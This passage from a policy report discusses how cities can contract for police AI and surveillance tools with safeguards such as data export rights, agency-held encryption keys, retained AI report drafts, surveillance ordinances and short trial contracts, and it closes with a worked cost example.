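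### Data an agency can take with it

A contract can require the supplier to export everything in a usable form, but the agency has to try the export to know whether it works. A sensible test would be to load a few hundred closed cases into another system and check that the footage, case numbers and access history transferred intact. The IT department has to repeat this test every year because formats change.

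European customers have more legal protection. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud services a right to switch. A supplier can require at most two months' notice, must normally complete the move within 30 days, and must leave the customer at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. The customer can take metadata as well as files. From January 12, 2027, the supplier may not charge for the switch.

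An American police department could write the same deadlines and ban on charges into its contract. In the earlier switching example, if the supplier had to move the old footage for free, the most it could charge without losing the department would fall from $1.09 million a year to $990,000. But the Data Act lets suppliers protect trade secrets, so a contract modelled on it could still lead to an argument like the one between New York's police and Palantir. The contract should list the analysis the agency expects to take with it.

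Export rights don't stop a supplier from reading an agency's data while the supplier holds it. An agency can prevent that by holding its own encryption keys, but it then loses some cloud functions. Stanley and Yu suggest that suppliers replace these with software that departments run on their own computers. They note that, by some analyses, AI models that anyone can run locally are only about a year behind the best cloud models. Stanley and Yu would make local processing a contracting requirement, and they point out that policymakers already restrict police technology in other ways, such as by banning Chinese drones.

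That would work better for some jobs than others. Transcribing an interview on a local computer is routine, but most police departments lack the servers and staff to run a citywide system of live cameras that way. A department could compromise by holding the keys to closed cases, which it rarely searches, and letting the supplier process open ones.

Durham, North Carolina, has made a partial attempt at such a safeguard. Enlace Latino NC's *More drones cameras and artificial intelligence* reports that on June 1, 2026, the city council voted 6–1 to renew and extend its Axon contract to eight years for $16 million. Two weeks later, before the city had signed, the council passed a resolution on how it would handle the data. The Herald-Sun's *N.C. City Sets Strict Limits on Police Drones, Cameras and Surveillance Data* (2026) reports that the city must keep the encryption keys for data in the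 cloud "to the maximum extent". That wording may require little of the city if staff decide that Fusus can't work without the keys.

Durham also barred suppliers from using city data to train AI and required every future surveillance contract to go to the council, including smaller ones that the city manager could previously approve alone. The timing was good because a council has more leverage before a contract is signed than after. But these rules were in a resolution, which directs the city's own staff, rather than an ordinance, and the city still had to get its terms into the contract with Axon.

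The ban on AI training may be the easiest condition to obtain. Under what appears to be Axon's standard AI appendix, found in documents from the City of Santa Ana, California, the company's data-sharing programme applies only if a customer opts in. Covington and Durham may have won something Axon would have agreed to anyway. The ban is still worth having in the contract, because Axon then can't remove it by changing its defaults without the city's consent.

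### Logs and drafts that somebody reads

The same Santa Ana appendix makes the customer responsible for checking the AI's output and watching for false positives and negatives. That is reasonable only if the customer has the records needed to check it. A contract should therefore require the product to keep the AI's first draft, the officer's changes, and a record of the software version and footage used for each report.

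Covington required the drafts as a condition of its purchase, although its state had no law like California's. Axon built the feature within months after California acted, so cities elsewhere can now ask for a setting that already exists. They would still have to store the drafts, which take little space because they are text, and answer requests from defence lawyers and the public.

A log is useful only if someone reviews it. Someone outside the unit that uses the tool could pick 20 reports at random each month and compare each draft with the final report and the footage. At an hour per report, the review would take about half a work week. Prosecutors can enforce this requirement more effectively than a council can, because they can refuse reports from a department that hasn't done the checks.

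### Rules before the purchase

Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS) laws try to make elected officials write the rules before police adopt a surveillance tool. Under the usual procedure, as EFF describes it, a department that wants a tool publishes an assessment of its impact and a proposed use policy. The public comments, and the council then decides whether to approve both the tool and the policy. After approval, the department reports every year on how it used the tool and whether it followed the policy.

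The ACLU of Northern California's *Surveillance Toolkit* includes a model text under which a council may approve a tool only if its benefits outweigh its costs, the policy protects civil rights, and no cheaper or less harmful alternative would work as well. The last condition directly affects vendors, because a department that has found one convenient supplier would have to consider alternatives.

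Austin's resolution also requires that council members and the public get the proposed policy at least two weeks before the vote, and that the relevant parts of the approved policy go into the supplier's contract. A supplier that breaks those rules would also breach its contract. The policy must say whether the supplier has to open its records to the city or to independent auditors.

The city attorney reviews the policy before publication, but the policy doesn't have to identify who drafted it. The department could attach a page listing any text, answers or slides the supplier provided, and mark the passages that remain in the final version. This would take perhaps an hour, and the city attorney and the council would know which sentences to check. With such a page, people at William & Mary would have learned that Flock had written the answers to a resident's questions. The requirement shouldn't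 ban vendor text, which may be accurate.

A stricter approach is to exclude vendors from the committees that draft contract language. The GovAI Coalition, which San José launched in 2023, had grown to more than 3,000 members from 900 public agencies by 2026. Kim and Kesari report that procurement is one of its core committees and that vendors may not serve on it. The committee can still ask vendors whether a clause is workable, but they can't vote on the wording. In April 2026, San José's council approved turning the coalition into an independent nonprofit. The exclusion will be a weaker safeguard if vendors fund the nonprofit.

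### What the surveillance ordinances have achieved

Counts of CCOPS laws vary with the date and the definition. EFF once counted 18 communities, while *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) cites a count of 25 jurisdictions by 2021. The early laws are concentrated in California and Massachusetts. The laws also differ in strength. According to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from the defence lawyers' association NACDL, Oakland and Davis, California, let people sue over violations. Enforcement there therefore doesn't depend entirely on the city policing itself.

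The early assessments were cautiously positive. Fidler and Liu (2020) wrote that Fidler's study of ordinances in 14 places found them "reasonably successful" so far. *New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021) found that the laws seemed to give the public more insight into what police were using. A summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells adds that in many places it was too early to tell, and that New York City had the weakest law and minimal compliance from its police. These studies are more than five years old, mostly concern disclosure, and don't establish that police behaved differently on the street.

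There is some evidence that the laws affect what police buy. Restore the Fourth's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances* reports that police in Somerville, Massachusetts, withdrew requests to use license plate readers and BriefCam, which searches video, after the city council pushed back during its review. Restore the Fourth campaigns for such laws, but a withdrawn request is a fairly concrete event. Departments may also never propose purchases they don't want to defend in public, and those cases would be hard to count.

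Oakland has one of the strongest laws, which requires the city council to consider the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission before approving any surveillance technology. Pandey and Saxena read 22 documents from three places and found that Oakland came closest to giving the public real control. They credit a binding veto, a reviewing body independent of the police, a burden of proof on the agency, and yearly reviews. But the commission consists of nine volunteers and has no full-time staff. Secure Justice, a local group, alleged in a lawsuit that the police and the city attorney's office had broken the law by not giving the commission documents it asked for.

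An ordinance also doesn't guarantee a particular result. Oakland's council approved its Flock cameras under this law. The law seems to have worked as designed, since the council decided in public after hearing the objections, though people who want fewer cameras may see the approval as a failure.

Other cities weakened their laws from the start or soon after. Detroit's 2021 ordinance requires a hearing and a council vote, but Pandey and Saxena report that it lets the police skip the vote in "exigent circumstances", which the police themselves define. Tawana Petty, who had organised against the city's facial recognition contract, called this a "predictable slippery slope". Austin's resolution has a narrower emergency exception. The city manager must approve it in writing, general crime reduction doesn't count as an emergency, and the council normally gets a report within 120 days. But Austin's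 staff can also exempt a tool from council approval by finding that it poses minimal risk.

San Diego's council exempted officers on federal task forces when it passed its surveillance ordinance in 2022, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2022), which opposed the exemption. In January 2024 the council voted 6–2 to narrow the law further but kept the core requirement that it approve use policies, according to Citizen Portal's *San Diego council adopts amended 'Trust' surveillance ordinance*. Some narrowing may be sensible, because a law that requires the council to review every security camera will use up the time members need for the tools that matter.

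Nondisclosure agreements can defeat even a good ordinance. An early review in Lawfare of the 14 laws found them promising but recommended that cities do more to stop vendors from demanding such agreements. After the stingray cases, the argument for banning them outright in surveillance contracts seems strong. A city could still protect a genuine trade secret by letting the council's own expert review it in confidence.

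### Short contracts and tests before renewal

Kim and Kesari sum up their advice on contract length as "no test, no renewal". They want shorter contracts, with renewal depending on how well the product performed. They also want the supplier to provide a fact sheet and update it whenever it retrains the model. The supplier then has something to lose if it doesn't cooperate, which isn't true halfway through a ten-year term.

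Axon has shown that it will agree to a one-year contract. In March 2026, Denver's council voted seven to six to approve a one-year, $150,000 contract for 50 Axon plate readers. According to the Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026), members argued about whether to wait for a task force to write the rules first. The majority didn't wait, so the one-year term served in place of a policy by giving the council a date to reconsider. The order was also small, with fewer than half as many cameras as Flock had run in Denver, according to CBS News' *Denver City Council approves contract*, and Axon had reason to be flexible with a new customer for its readers.

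Exit clauses tied to the budget are more common and less useful. Under Fort Bend County's (2026) addendum with Axon, the agreement ends if the Texas county doesn't appropriate enough money. Officials who found an AI tool inaccurate would have to cut its funding to use that clause, which is awkward if the same budget line pays for body cameras.

San José has the clearest working model for deciding which purchases need testing. When a department asks to buy something, the city's Digital Privacy Office rates the risk and approves low-risk purchases without further review. For high-risk purchases, it assesses the likely impact and requires the supplier to complete the AI FactSheet. Cybersecurity and privacy staff then review the answers, and testing and monitoring follow. Kim and Kesari say the office does this work within the IT department and has no budget line of its own. They don't report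 how many purchases the office has changed or stopped.

Suppliers often leave performance results off the sheet, so a city could treat a bid with blanks as incomplete. It could also attach the completed sheet to the contract, which would make a false figure a breach.

Johnson and colleagues found cities using another GovAI document, a legal addendum that requires suppliers to plan for AI incidents, fix them, and give the government a way to monitor and audit performance. Most cities used only the parts that mattered most to them. Three had also set up a separate AI review outside the formal purchasing process, which can catch free and cheap tools that never reach a contract negotiation. This review works best where every purchase goes through one system. In a city where the police can buy software without telling the IT department, reviewers may never hear about the purchase.

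Two longer templates cover the whole process. IEEE 3119-2025, a standard from an international engineering association, guides buyers through defining the problem, asking for bids, evaluating suppliers and monitoring the contract. The EU's model clauses for buying AI come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version turns many of the EU AI Act's requirements into promises to the buyer, including audit rights and a duty to help explain individual decisions. Both versions are voluntary annexes, so the buyer still needs a main contract for price and liability. Kim and Kesari suggest that a working group of states could turn the IEEE standard into model clauses within 12 months. They call the EU's clauses a "proven" template but report no results from purchases that used them.

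### A seven-year bundle, rewritten

Suppose a supplier offers a department of 150 officers a seven-year bundle of cameras, Tasers, evidence storage and an AI plan for $4,000 per officer a year. That comes to $600,000 a year, or $4.2 million in all. The council would approve the whole bundle in one vote. These figures are invented.

The city first asks for separate prices. The equipment and storage cost $3,000 per officer, and the AI plan costs $1,600. The bundle costs $4,000, which is $600 less than buying both separately, so adding the AI raises the price by $1,000 per officer.

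The city then buys the equipment for three years, with options for two two-year extensions. The supplier charges 5% more for the shorter commitment. Only 50 officers get the AI, for one year at the full standalone price, while the rest write reports as before. The contract lets the city extend the AI to all officers afterwards at the bundle's price of $1,000 if the AI passes an independent test. The federal buying-in rule recommends price options of this kind.

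Before signing, the council adopts a use policy that marks the supplier's contributions. The contract requires the AI's drafts to be kept, bans training on city data, and requires a yearly trial export and a council vote before new functions are used. The city keeps the encryption keys to closed cases. A half-time contract manager oversees these safeguards for $60,000 a year, and tests and exports cost $50,000 in the first year.

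| Cost per year | Original bundle | First year of revised deal | Later years if AI passes | Later years if city drops AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and storage | $450,000 | $472,500 | $472,500 | $472,500 |
| AI plan | $150,000 | $80,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| Tests and exports | $0 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Contract manager | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | $600,000 | $662,500 | $707,500 | $542,500 |

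Over seven years, the city pays about $4.9 million if it keeps the AI, 17% more than for the original bundle. If it drops the AI after the first year, it pays $3.9 million, about $280,000 less than for the bundle. The safeguards therefore work like insurance, and they cost the most when the product turns out to be good.

Most of that cost is for staff and testing. In the later years with AI, the city pays $85,000 for these and loses a $22,500 discount by choosing the shorter term. Without the price option, it would also pay $90,000 a year more for the AI, so the option is worth more to the city than any other term in the contract.

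The department gives up some convenience too. Most officers wait a year for the AI, and the department can't use new functions until the council approves them. Detectives can't use the supplier's search on closed cases unless someone unlocks the files. A city may reasonably decide that locking those files isn't worth the inconvenience.

The test needs more planning than the price does. The Manchester trial of Draft One, with 755 reports, was too small to detect a saving of five minutes per report. Halving its uncertainty would take about four times as many reports, or about 3,000. If 50 officers used the AI and 50 wrote as usual, each would need to write about 30 reports, which is feasible in a year. The city should set the passing score before it sees the results, and the score should cover accuracy as well as time.

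### Small agencies and reluctant suppliers

A police department with 20 officers can't hire a half-time contract manager or run a trial with 3,000 reports. This is the best objection to the approach, and San José's success doesn't resolve it, since few departments have the support of a large Silicon Valley city's IT staff. Johnson and colleagues also found that employees in smaller cities were less likely to know about existing resources.

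Sharing the work among agencies helps more than simplifying it. If five similar departments shared the contract manager and the AI test in the example, each would pay about $15,000 a year for them instead of $75,000. Each would also pay $10,000 for its own trial export. A state or purchasing cooperative could test a product once and publish the results for hundreds of agencies to use. Each local council would still have to decide whether it wanted the tool.

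A small city with almost no capacity for oversight should choose the contract conditions that need the least upkeep. A separate price, a one-year term for AI, a ban on training and a setting that keeps drafts all take effect when the city signs or switches them on. Agency-held encryption keys and technical audits need skilled people for as long as the contract lasts. Pandey and Saxena recommend that governments pay for independent review, and Oakland's experience supports this. An oversight body that exists only on paper may do harm by letting a council believe that somebody is checking.

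Suppliers may also refuse to bid, especially small ones that can't vouch for a model they license from someone else. Kim and Kesari argue that standard clauses would help newcomers, who could learn one set of expectations instead of negotiating with every city. That seems right if the clauses are short and most agencies use the same ones, because a different audit clause in each city would favour the companies with the most lawyers.

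The recent cases suggest that a large supplier will agree to more than its standard contract offers. Denver got a one-year term for its plate readers, and Covington's commissioners approved a contract with a long list of restrictions. But both of those deals went through, and a case where a supplier rejected a small town's demands might never make the news. A city can protect itself by deciding in advance which conditions it would give up. If the only bidder rejects a basic one, such as a usable data export, the city has learned that leaving that supplier could be difficult.

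Refusing a product also has drawbacks. At Covington's September meeting, a current and a former detective who had used plate readers to solve a 2022 murder spoke in support of the technology. The commissioners still removed Axon's readers from the contract. Other cities would have weighed the same evidence differently, and an effective safeguard leaves them free to do so.
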